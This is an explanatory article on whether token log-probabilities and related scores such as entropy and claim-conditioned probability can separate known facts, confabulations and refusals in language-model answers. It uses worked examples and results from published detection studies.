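# Telling known facts, invented facts and refusals apart by token log-probabilities

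## Token log-probabilities and the three kinds of answer

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation. Some companies that sell access to models return these probabilities along with the text, usually as logarithms, called log-probabilities or "logprobs". Many developers read them as the model's confidence in what it writes. That reading matters most for statements of fact, because models sometimes invent facts, and an invented birthplace looks just like a real one. If log-probabilities differed between real and invented facts, a reader could use them to screen an answer without looking anything up. Whether they can be used this way depends on how the model produces them and what they measure.

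### How a model writes a sentence

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of long or rare words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, most with probabilities near zero at any given point. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and has the model compute a new distribution, repeating until the answer is complete. In the example, after "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

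Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "your" would follow "thanks for" about 15 times in 100. With sampling, the same question can get a different answer each time.

A language model answers a question the same way it continues any other text, by predicting the next token. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, Jurafsky and Martin expect "Charles" to be very likely, and then "Darwin" to be very likely after "Charles". Each token's probability is conditional on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has already generated.

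A base model is trained only to predict text. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the base model further on data that includes instructions paired with suitable responses. Assistants also learn when to decline a question during post-training.

### Log-probability, entropy and AUROC

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

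logprob = ln p(token | all the text before it)

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a log-probability is never positive. Zero means certainty, and more negative means less probable.

| Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 |

The log scale places likely tokens close together and unlikely ones further apart. Probabilities from 50% to 100% fall between −0.69 and 0, while each tenfold drop in probability subtracts 2.30. Raising *e* to the log-probability gives the original probability. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for Google's developers, gives the example of a model classifying a lukewarm restaurant comment as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, or about 98%, and "Positive" has −4.82, or a little under 1%.

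Logarithms are convenient because they turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) points out that the sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens is the log-probability of the whole sequence. For two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, the natural logarithms add up to −5.30, which is a probability of 0.005 for the pair.

A log-probability describes the one token that the model wrote. Entropy describes the whole distribution it came from, by measuring how widely the probability is spread:

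H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w), summed over every token w that could come next

A token sampled with probability 0.02 has a log-probability of −3.91, whether it was one of fifty equally likely candidates or had a single rival with probability 0.98. The entropy is 3.91 in the first case, because the probability was spread evenly, and only 0.10 in the second, because nearly all of it was on the token that wasn't drawn.

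The last of the three measures grades a detector. Any rule that turns token probabilities into a number for how suspect an answer looks is a score, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one:

AUROC = (false–true pairs in the right order) ÷ (all false–true pairs), with a tie counting as half

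Suppose two false answers have suspicion scores of 5 and 2, and two true answers have scores of 3 and 1. The false answer has the higher score in three of the four false-true pairs (all but 2 against 3), so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and an uninformative one has 0.5 (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. It therefore does not measure calibration, which means that answers given a 70% probability of being right are right 70% of the time.

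### Known facts, confabulations and refusals

A model asked where a person was born may state a known fact, meaning a true claim that it learned in training and can reproduce. It may instead confabulate, meaning that it makes up a specific claim and states it as if it were known. Or it may refuse to answer, either because it doesn't know the fact or because its developers' policy rules out giving it, as with a private person's home address.

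Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that nobody can verify from outside whether a model has a given piece of knowledge, since a fact may be stored but inaccessible. They instead test the model's behaviour by asking the same question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings and no added hints. They count the knowledge as accessible if any version produces the right answer. About ten paraphrases are enough for stable results. A question about a fictitious person avoids this difficulty because there are no facts about that person for the model to know.

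Refusals need their own category because much of the research has grouped them with errors. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, all with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors the team surveyed, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The difference matters to readers because "I don't know" prompts them to look elsewhere, while a fluent wrong birthplace gives them no reason to.

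"Hallucination" is the literature's broader and more familiar word for false or unsupported output. The main objection to it comes from psychiatry, where a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue that models have no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake one for reality. In clinical use, confabulation means producing a false memory with no intent to deceive, which seems closer to what happens when a model fills a gap. Smith and colleagues grant that the word is less well known and less evocative. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that it is more neutral towards people with mental health disorders, but also calls both words anthropomorphizing analogies. The US standards agency, NIST, uses "confabulation" as the name of the risk in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024)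 and treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial.

According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, the clinical analogy holds only for observable behaviour: patients and models both fill gaps with something coherent, but the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Other candidate terms include "fabrication", which about 40% of researchers preferred in a study cited by Kim and colleagues, and "shameless guesses". Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* proposes the latter, arguing that training rewards a right guess and does not punish a wrong one.

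Writers who use the term "confabulation" disagree about what it covers. For Farquhar and colleagues, a confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, in that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gets wrong by one letter. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that no rephrasing or change of settings can correct. They would probably call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion" instead, since some runs produce the right answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines confabulation more simply, as producing an answer without sufficient knowledge to support it. This definition is the most useful for discussing probabilities because it depends on the knowledge behind the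 answer, so even a lucky guess counts as a confabulation.

### The argument from probability to truth

The argument for using token log-probabilities to detect false statements goes back at least to *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentions Messi often may give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", the model lacks the relevant information, so the distribution may be flat and whichever profession it generates is likely to be false. The paper concludes that factual sentences tend to contain more probable tokens and have lower entropy, while hallucinations tend to come from flat distributions.

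The argument needs one more term. A fact-bearing token is a token whose replacement would change what the sentence claims, such as a birthplace or a year. With that in hand, the reasoning has four steps:

- Premise 1: when a model knows a fact, its fact-bearing tokens get high probability.
- Premise 2: when it does not know, probability spreads over many candidates, so whichever one it writes is improbable.
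- Conclusion A: improbable tokens signal invention.
- Conclusion B: probable tokens signal truth.

Premise 2 is somewhat intuitive even for a very capable model. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr." followed by a blank. Readers can tell that a surname comes next, but not which one. "Smith" is the best guess, but still a poor one. If the probability were split equally among forty surnames, each would have a probability of 0.025, or a log-probability of −3.69, and greedy decoding would not help because all the candidates would be equally improbable.

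If both premises held without exception, Conclusion A would follow from Premise 1, at least for fact-bearing tokens. Known facts would never produce an improbable fact-bearing token, so an improbable one would mean the model didn't know the fact. People who apply the conclusion often drop the restriction to fact-bearing tokens and look at every token. By Premise 2, a probable token would rule out a blind guess, so the model would have to have learned the claim somewhere, but Conclusion B also requires that what it learned is true. Farquhar and colleagues put cases where it is false in a separate class, in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception.

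Manakul and colleagues present the premises as tendencies, though, and a tendency for invented facts to contain improbable tokens does not mean that statements with improbable tokens are usually invented. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of invented facts and 5% of known facts contain an improbable fact-bearing token. If one statement in ten is invented, a detector that flags such tokens will flag 80 inventions and 45 known facts in 1,000 statements, so 64% of its flags will be correct. If one statement in a hundred is invented, about 14% will be correct. The strength of Conclusion A therefore depends on how often the model invents facts, which log-probabilities do not measure.

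Both conclusions are still in everyday use. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) restates the argument with the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in", where "Germany" is probable and "Mars" is not, and flags any token whose probability falls below a threshold. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool meant partly for compliance officers and other people who do not program. The tool colours each token by its probability, from dark green at 0.8 and above to red below 0.2, to show auditors where a model is "guessing". In one of the paper's worked examples, a developer takes the low probabilities in a false phrase to confirm that the model was uncertain. Dong calls log-probabilities a direct measure of the model's confidence.

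OpenAI is more careful in its guide, which has a model read an article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace and judge, with a single "True" or "False", whether the article contains enough information to answer a given question. Of two questions that the guide classes as only partly covered, the model answered "False" to one with a probability of 99.14% and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI writes that confidence measures "certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct", which is hard to reconcile with Conclusion B.

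### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model who Marie Curie was, and it answers, "Marie Curie was a pioneering scientist, born in Warsaw in 1867." The user then asks about the chemist Edmund Varrowby, though no known chemist has that name. On one run the model answers, "Edmund Varrowby was a chemist, born in Leeds in 1823." On another it answers, "I am not aware of any chemist called Edmund Varrowby."

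The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from an actual model. The table shows only four tokens from each answer, in the order they appear.

| Answer | Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact (Curie) | "Marie" | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| | "pioneering" | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| | "Warsaw" | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| | "1867" | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Invented fact (Varrowby) | "Edmund" | 0.35 | −1.05 |
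| | "Leeds" | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| | "in" | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| | "1823" | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| Refusal (Varrowby) | "I" | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| | "aware" | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| | "of" | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| | "Varrowby" | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Each probability is conditional on the text before it, so 0.03 is the probability of "1823" given that the model has already written that Varrowby was born in Leeds. The table treats every entry as a single token, but a real model would probably split a rare surname like "Varrowby" into several tokens, each with its own probability.

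## Improbable tokens in true answers

In the worked example, "pioneering" has a probability of 0.08 in the true answer about Marie Curie, and "Leeds" has 0.06 in the invented answer about Edmund Varrowby. The auditing tool by Lucas and colleagues would colour both red. But "pioneering" is correct, and its probability is low because the model could just as well have continued with "Polish", "brilliant" or "physicist", so the probability was split among them. Most answers longer than a few words have points where several words would fit, so Conclusion A (improbable tokens signal invention) can mistake ordinary true sentences for invented ones.

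### Uncertainty about wording and about fact

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) compares two sentences about lakes. Suppose a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" and gives "Finland" a probability of 5%. Only one country is right (Sweden), so the low probability is a good reason to suspect the claim. Now suppose the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" 5%. The other 95% may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which are all compatible with beautiful lakes, so the 5% isn't the probability that Sweden's lakes are beautiful. "Finland" and "lakes" have the same log-probability, −3.00.

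A model can be uncertain about a fact or about wording, where "wording" includes the choice of what to mention. Uncertainty about facts is called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance and shrinks with more training. Uncertainty about wording is called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability of text and would remain in an infinitely large model.

Replacing "lakes" with "landscapes" changes the claim, so "lakes" is a fact-bearing token. Conclusion A is therefore false here even when restricted to fact-bearing tokens. The error is in Premise 1, that a model gives high probability to the fact-bearing tokens of a fact it knows. A model may have learned that Sweden's lakes are beautiful and still give "lakes" a probability of 5%, because it has learned about the cities too. The premise is only plausible where the earlier text has settled which fact comes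 next, as "the largest lake in the country of" does.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that GPT-3's log-probabilities represent uncertainty over tokens, or ways of expressing a claim, rather than over the claim itself. If a claim has many paraphrases, each one may have a low log-probability. With twenty equally likely phrasings, for instance, a model certain of the claim would give each one a probability of 0.05. Adding the twenty probabilities would recover the certainty, but a complex claim has far too many paraphrases to list. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words instead.

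### Telling the two apart

To test whether a model's internal workings distinguish the two uncertainties, Ahdritz and colleagues needed examples of each. Nobody knows the true distribution of text, so they approximated it with a larger model. They ran a small and a large model on the same passages and selected tokens where the small model's entropy was high. They attributed the small model's uncertainty to a lack of knowledge if the large model's entropy was near zero, since a model with more knowledge could predict the token, and to the text itself if the large model was also uncertain.

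In one of their passages, about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the two models' predictions differed sharply for the first name of his supervisor, Max Born. The small model's top candidates were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert". For the main experiments with Meta's LLaMA models, the team used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because a large model that had memorised an article would also predict its wording with certainty.

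They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that used the numbers the small model computes internally while it processes text to predict whether the large model would be certain. Because the two models' entropies correlate strongly, the probe could have done fairly well just by tracking the small model's entropy. To rule this out, they compared only tokens where the small model's entropy fell in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits (1.39 to 2.08 in natural logarithms).

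With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 65B as the large one, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia. Without further training, it scored 0.88 on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.79 on computer code. The best threshold on the small model's own entropy gave only 0.54 on Wikipedia, partly by design, because all the tokens in a band have similar entropy. Even when two tokens have similar entropy, though, the model's internal numbers can differ in a way that predicts which kind of uncertainty is present.

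The 0.93 comes from an easier version of the task that leaves out borderline tokens. With those included, accuracy fell from 85% to about 75%. The test sets also held equal numbers of both kinds of token. Ahdritz and colleagues say that on ordinary text, where the numbers are unequal, their classifiers still miss too many cases to be practical. The labels are also imperfect, because a fact that neither model had learned counts as unpredictable text. The team tried to build a cleaner test from questions with exactly one answer and questions with many, but couldn't produce a diverse enough set.

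They also proposed a method that needs no larger model, based on the idea that a model should copy a hint when only one answer can be right and be less likely to when many can. In their illustration, the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" gives probabilities of 0.4 for "Sweden", 0.4 for "Norway" and 0.2 for "Europe", which is an entropy of 1.05. The method places the completed sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden" before the prompt, as if it came from a separate document, and the model predicts again. "Sweden" rises to 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.39. The method repeats this with the other candidates and takes the lowest entropy as its score. A low score suggests uncertainty about a fact. For LLaMA 7B this gave an AUROC of about 0.7, against about 0.55 for plain entropy. The method failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat any hint.

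### Rare names, split names and dates

A correct name in a true answer can be improbable because it is rare. If a model's training text mentioned a village doctor only once, the model might give the right surname a probability of 0.2 and spread the rest over more common ones. An answer with the right surname would be true, and its low probability would correctly reflect the model's weak knowledge. It is hard to say whether such an answer is a known fact or a lucky guess.

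Rare names also tend to consist of several tokens. Curie's maiden name, Skłodowska, might become "Sk", "ł", "od" and "owska". If each token had a probability of 0.9, the whole name would have a probability of 0.66, while a common surname that fits in one token would have 0.9. Spelling variants can lower token probabilities too, since many English texts write "Sklodowska" with a plain "l". A model that assigned all its probability to this name might still split it between the spellings, giving "ł" 0.6 and "l" 0.4. The plain spelling would then contain a token with a log-probability of −0.92.

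Splitting also makes it unclear which token contains the fact. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions and answers in four languages, gives the example of a wrong price, "$1,699", which is split into "$", "1", "," and "699". A correct price could also contain the dollar sign and the comma, so labelling those tokens true or false would be arbitrary. The researchers labelled whole claims instead.

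Dates have several correct forms. After "Marie Curie was born on", a model might assign "November" a probability of 0.55 and "7" a probability of 0.40, because some writers put the month first and others the day. If it writes "7 November 1867", the "7" has a log-probability of −0.92, even if the model would never give any other date.

### Sentence length and word frequency

Multiplying token probabilities over a whole sentence compounds these local effects, because each factor is at most 1 and adding words can only lower the sentence's probability. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, show how large the effect is. They gave true and false sentences to OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, and recorded the probability of each. The log-probabilities below are calculated from their figures.

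| Sentence | True? | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O is water, which is essential for humans | Yes | 6.64 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −34.9 |
| Humans don't need water | No | 2.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −22.1 |
| The world is round and rotates | Yes | 2.96 × 10⁻¹¹ | −24.2 |
| The Earth is flat | No | 5.27 × 10⁻⁷ | −14.5 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | Yes | 2.89 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −22.0 |
| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | No | 4.56 × 10⁻¹² | −26.1 |
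| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | Yes | 5.78 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −35.1 |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player | Yes | 1.52 × 10⁻²¹ | −47.9 |
| Jennifer Aniston is a female person | Yes | 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −31.2 |
| Jennifer Aniston is not an actress | No | 1.14 × 10⁻¹¹ | −25.2 |

The false sentence about water is about 400,000 times as probable as the true one, probably in large part because it is half as long. "Basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player, makes a true sentence far less probable than the false one about baseball, and a misspelt name lowers a sentence's probability even more. The two sentences about Jennifer Aniston have the same number of words, and Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the true one is so improbable because it is too obvious for anyone to write down.

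Sentence probability is a better guide to truth when two sentences are nearly identical. For example, "basketball player" is about 63 times as probable as "baseball player". The researchers tried to use this by comparing the probability of the same sentence after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", which cancels out the effects of length and word frequency. Choosing the more probable version was right 56% of the time across six topics, compared with 50% for guessing. OPT-6.7b is weak by current standards, and a stronger model might well do better on that test. But the effect of length on sentence probability follows from the arithmetic and applies to any model.

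### A mountain with two heights

A 2016 survey using satellite positioning found that Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, is 1,611 metres high, but some government websites still give an older figure of 1,622. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* examines how two OpenAI models complete the sentence "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". Both models split the number into tokens, and the two heights differ only in the token after "1" and ",".

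| Model and prompt | "611" | "622" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75.29% | 23.68% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, after "There is $1,622 in my bank account." | 32.1% | 67.9% |

In 500 runs of the plain prompt, GPT-4o gave 1,611 metres 494 times and 1,622 six times. Adding the unrelated sentence about the bank balance made the outdated height, 1,622, more likely than the true one. The true height, 1,611, then had a log-probability of −1.14.

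This case differs from "pioneering" because the two heights contradict each other, so the uncertainty is about the fact. It also doesn't fit Premise 2, under which probability spreads over many candidates when a model lacks knowledge. Here nearly all the probability is on two numbers, and the model probably learned both from its training text. If GPT-4o writes "622" at 0.7%, a detector that flags the token will catch a false claim but will be wrong to label it invented.

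### Claim-conditioned probability

If the trouble with improbable tokens is mostly wording, an obvious fix is to leave wording out of the calculation. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, do this with a score called claim-conditioned probability (CCP). They divide what this section has called wording into two parts. A model may be uncertain about which type of claim to make next, such as a person's field of study or year of graduation, and about the surface form, such as "art" or "painting". Neither kind of uncertainty makes a text less factual. The uncertainty that matters for fact-checking is about the content of a claim once its type is settled, for example whether the person studied painting, acting or sculpture.

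CCP is therefore the probability of a word's meaning, given the text so far and the type of claim:

CCP(word) = P(meaning | text so far, claim type)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(meaning and claim type | text so far) ÷ P(claim type | text so far)

The researchers assume that each meaning belongs to only one claim type. "Born in Warsaw" can only be a claim about a birthplace, for instance, so once the meaning is fixed, the type is too. The top line then reduces to P(meaning | text so far). Several words can share a meaning, and several meanings can share a claim type, so each probability is a sum over candidate words:

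CCP(word) = (total probability of candidates with the same meaning) ÷ (total probability of candidates with the same claim type)

To sort the candidates, the method takes the ten most probable words at each position and swaps each one in for the word the model wrote. A smaller natural language inference (NLI) model then judges whether the new version entails the original, contradicts it or does neither. If the new version entails the original, the candidate has the same meaning and counts in both sums. If it contradicts the original, the candidate has the same claim type but a different meaning, so it counts only in the bottom sum. If it does neither, the candidate belongs to a different type of claim and counts in neither sum. In one of the paper's examples, the candidates at one position include several years and "Norway", and the method ignores "Norway".

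Suppose the candidates after "Marie Curie was a" include the following, with made-up probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "pioneering" |
|---|---|---|
| "pioneering" | 0.08 | Same meaning |
| "groundbreaking" | 0.06 | Same meaning |
| "trailblazing" | 0.02 | Same meaning |
| "minor" | 0.01 | Contradiction |
| "Polish" | 0.35 | Different type of claim |
| "physicist" | 0.25 | Different type of claim |
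| "renowned" | 0.12 | Different type of claim |

The words with the same meaning add up to 0.16, and including the contradiction brings the total to 0.17:

CCP("pioneering") = 0.16 ÷ 0.17 = 0.94

For "Warsaw", suppose that the word itself has 0.98, "Paris" has 0.01 and "1867" has 0.005. "Paris" contradicts "Warsaw", while "1867" would begin a different type of claim:

CCP("Warsaw") = 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.01) = 0.99

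CCP raises the score of "Pioneering" from 0.08 to 0.94 and hardly changes that of "Warsaw". It would not raise the score of the invented "Leeds" nearly as much. If other towns shared a probability of 0.60, the CCP of "Leeds" would be 0.06 ÷ 0.66, or 0.09.

To score a whole claim, the method multiplies the CCPs of its words and subtracts the product from 1, so a higher score means a more suspect claim. Function words such as "the" and "of" get a CCP of 1. The method combines tokens into whole words where necessary, so a name split into several tokens gets one CCP.

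CCP depends on the NLI model to compare unfinished sentences, so the model might have to decide whether "born on 7" contradicts "born on November". Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge that it was originally trained for a slightly different use. CCP also doesn't correct for conflicting records. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and Mount Bartle Frere, "622" really does contradict "611", so the CCP of "611" would be about 0.76, almost the same as its plain probability.

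### Results on generated biographies

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the score by having seven models write biographies of well-known people in one or more of four languages. Most of the tests used 100 names per language. GPT-4 split the biographies into short claims. The team labelled the English claims with FactScore, an automatic checker that consults Wikipedia. People labelled the claims in the other languages and a sample of 100 English claims. The "plain probability" score is 1 minus the product of the probabilities of the words in a claim. The figures are AUROCs.

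| Language | Model | Labels | CCP | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Mistral 7b | FactScore | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| English | Vicuna 13b | FactScore | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| English | Jais 13b | FactScore | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| English | GPT-3.5-turbo | FactScore | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| English | Vicuna 13b | Human | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | Yi 6b | Human | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Arabic | Jais 13b | Human | 0.66 | 0.59 |
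| Arabic | GPT-4 | Human | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Russian | Vikhr 7b | Human | 0.68 | 0.63 |

CCP scores higher than plain probability in every row, usually by 0.05 to 0.12, which suggests that wording accounts for much of the noise in plain probability. The gain is smallest for the two OpenAI models, where the differences are within the margin of error. OpenAI's software returned only five candidates per position instead of ten, though in a separate test this lowered the score by just 0.02. Also, only 15 of GPT-4's 200 labelled claims were false, too few for a precise estimate.

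Individual errors fit this explanation. In a biography of the singer Madonna, CCP flagged a false statement that she had won 20 Grammy Awards, while plain probability flagged a correct claim. Fadeeva and colleagues report that plain probability generally raises many more false alarms than CCP, and token scores also flagged too much on the HalluEntity benchmark. But even with CCP, most of the AUROCs are below 0.7, which means a random true claim looks more suspect than a random false one over 30% of the time.

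### Later tests of the repair

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, extended the test to eight subjects, including cities, films and historical events, using text from Mistral 7B. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged claims that are false and recall is the share of false claims that are flagged. Random flagging scores roughly the proportion of false claims in the text. CCP beat plain probability on all eight subjects, scoring 0.50 against 0.41 on biographies and 0.17 against 0.14 on events. Average token entropy, which doesn't separate wording from fact, tied with CCP on inventions and books. A detector the team trained on labelled biographies beat CCP on every subject, scoring 0.66 on biographies and 0.37 on events. It uses token probabilities and the model's attention weights,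 which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

In *MUCH*, Dentan and colleagues tested CCP on 20,751 claims in English, French, German and Spanish from four small open models. Its AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.732 for the plain probability of the tokens. Running the NLI model added 124% to the time the models took to write the answers, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of 8% or less on their own equipment. CCP did better in English than in the other languages, which the team attributes to the NLI model's English training. It caught only 23.5% of the false claims when the threshold was set so that 80% of flags were correct.

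The most recent test, from the same group, is *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026). It still looks for contradictions among the candidates but drops the NLI model. After "and $1,", the candidates "699" and "499" are rival prices, whereas after "$1,699 with", the candidates "an" and "the" only lead to different phrasings. To tell such cases apart, the method uses word statistics from Wikipedia to find tokens that often appear next to the same neighbours. Such tokens can usually replace each other, so the method treats them as contradictory. It then combines this with the candidates' probabilities.

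Across 16 models, CCP still had the best overall AUROC, and the new method came second with about an eighth of the computation. The new method did better than CCP on the most suspect claims, which matter most to someone who can check only a few. Up to the point where each method had caught a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78% of the new method's flags were correct, against 69% for CCP, so more than a fifth of the claims it flagged were true. Dentan and colleagues chose their settings on the same 698 hand-labelled answers, which may make the result look better than it is, but the method kept its favourable balance of accuracy and computation on 4,673 other answers.

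## Improbable tokens in invented facts about a fictitious person

A detector built on token probabilities also has to catch invented facts. This depends on Premise 2, that a model's probability spreads over many candidates when it doesn't know a fact. Testing this premise requires questions whose answers the model cannot know, and the simplest are about people who never existed.

### Why fictitious people make a clean test

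A model cannot guess Edmund Varrowby's birthplace correctly by luck, and nobody has to check its answer against a record.

Obscure real people are harder to use than fictitious ones. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher with no known namesake, asked dozens of models for his biography and marked the errors by hand. Thirteen of the 33 models in his ranking made none, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Grok 4 made at least nine, including awards he never won. GPT-4o made only two, so it had evidently learned a good deal about him, and an improbable token in its biography could have reflected faint knowledge rather than none.

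It is hard to make sure that a fictitious person's name doesn't occur in the model's training text. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, a large set of questions about things that don't exist, Jung and Gonen (2026) searched 3.4 billion documents for each made-up name and dropped any name with an exact match. They also checked a subset by web search, which flagged 4.6% as existing after all. A real person whom no training document mentions wouldn't affect the test, since the model couldn't have learned anything about them.

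The test covers only cases where the model knows nothing about the person, so it can't show how probable a model's tokens are when the model has learned something false about a well-known person.

### The Varrowby answer, token by token

In one run of the worked example, the model answers that Varrowby was a chemist, born in Leeds in 1823. Suppose it continues, "He taught at Owens College", which was a real college in Manchester. The table below leaves out punctuation and treats each word as one token. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

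| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Edmund" | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| "Varrowby" | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| "was" | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| "a" | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| "chemist" | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| "born" | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| "in" | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| "Leeds" | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| "in" | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| "1823" | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| "He" | 0.65 | −0.43 |
| "taught" | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| "at" | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| "Owens" | 0.04 | −3.22 |
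| "College" | 0.98 | −0.02 |

"Edmund" has a probability of only 0.35 because the model could also have declined to answer, and "I", the first word of the refusal, had 0.60. The surname and "chemist" come from the user's question, so the model can write them without knowing anything about Varrowby. "Born in" should be followed by a place, which the question doesn't supply. Many towns are about equally plausible, and the one the model writes gets 0.06. At the same point in the answer about Marie Curie, "Warsaw" had 0.98.

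The probability rises at "in", which is predictable from the grammar, and falls again at the year. It drops less at "taught", where "worked", "studied" and "discovered" would also fit. The model also has no basis for choosing "Owens", but once it has written that, hardly anything except "College" can follow. The largest drops therefore come where a new detail begins, and the tokens that complete the detail are as probable as any token in a true sentence.

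Suppose the model invented the town name Huddersfield, split into "Hudders" with a probability of 0.02 and "field" with 0.999. The log-probability drops to −3.91 at "Hudders" but is practically 0 at "field", which is equally invented, because no other English town starts with "Hudders". Averaging over the two tokens would halve the drop. The log-probability recovers less when several names share a beginning. For example, after "New", a model might give "castle" a probability of 0.65 and split the rest among "port", "bury" and "ark".

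Some details never recover, because their later parts don't follow from the earlier ones. A birthday is the standard example, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses it for facts with no pattern that a model could learn. If a model considered all 365 days equally likely for Varrowby, each would have a probability of 0.0027, or a log-probability of −5.90. Written as "March 14", the date splits into two choices:

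ln p("March") = ln(31 ÷ 365) = −2.47

ln p("14" | "March") = ln(1 ÷ 31) = −3.43

The two add up to −5.90 again, but the second token is the less probable one. Knowing the month doesn't help with the day.

Years can behave like this too. If the tokenizer splits "1823" into "182" and "3", the model might assign a probability of 0.25 to the decade and 0.12 to the last digit. The probability of the whole year is still 0.03. A detector that flags tokens below 0.1 would flag the year if it were a single token but miss it when it is split in two, even though the year's probability is the same in both cases.

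### The first token of an invention

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, looked for this drop in real output. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses to tasks with source material, such as summarising an article or answering a question from a set of passages. Annotators had marked the parts of each response that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. Snel and Oh recomputed the scores behind every token in the responses of four open models (Mistral 7B Instruct and the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2).

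The four sets of responses contained 6,857 marked stretches, with a median length of six to eight tokens depending on the model. The researchers grouped the marked tokens by their position in the stretch and measured how well various scores separated each group from unmarked tokens. For the first token of a stretch, entropy and perplexity, a related measure, reached an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every score had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5. The tokens' own probabilities were also lowest at the first position.

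This fits the Varrowby answer, where "Owens" is improbable but "College" is not. It also means a detector that scores each token separately will miss most of the tokens in a typical invention, even when it flags the first.

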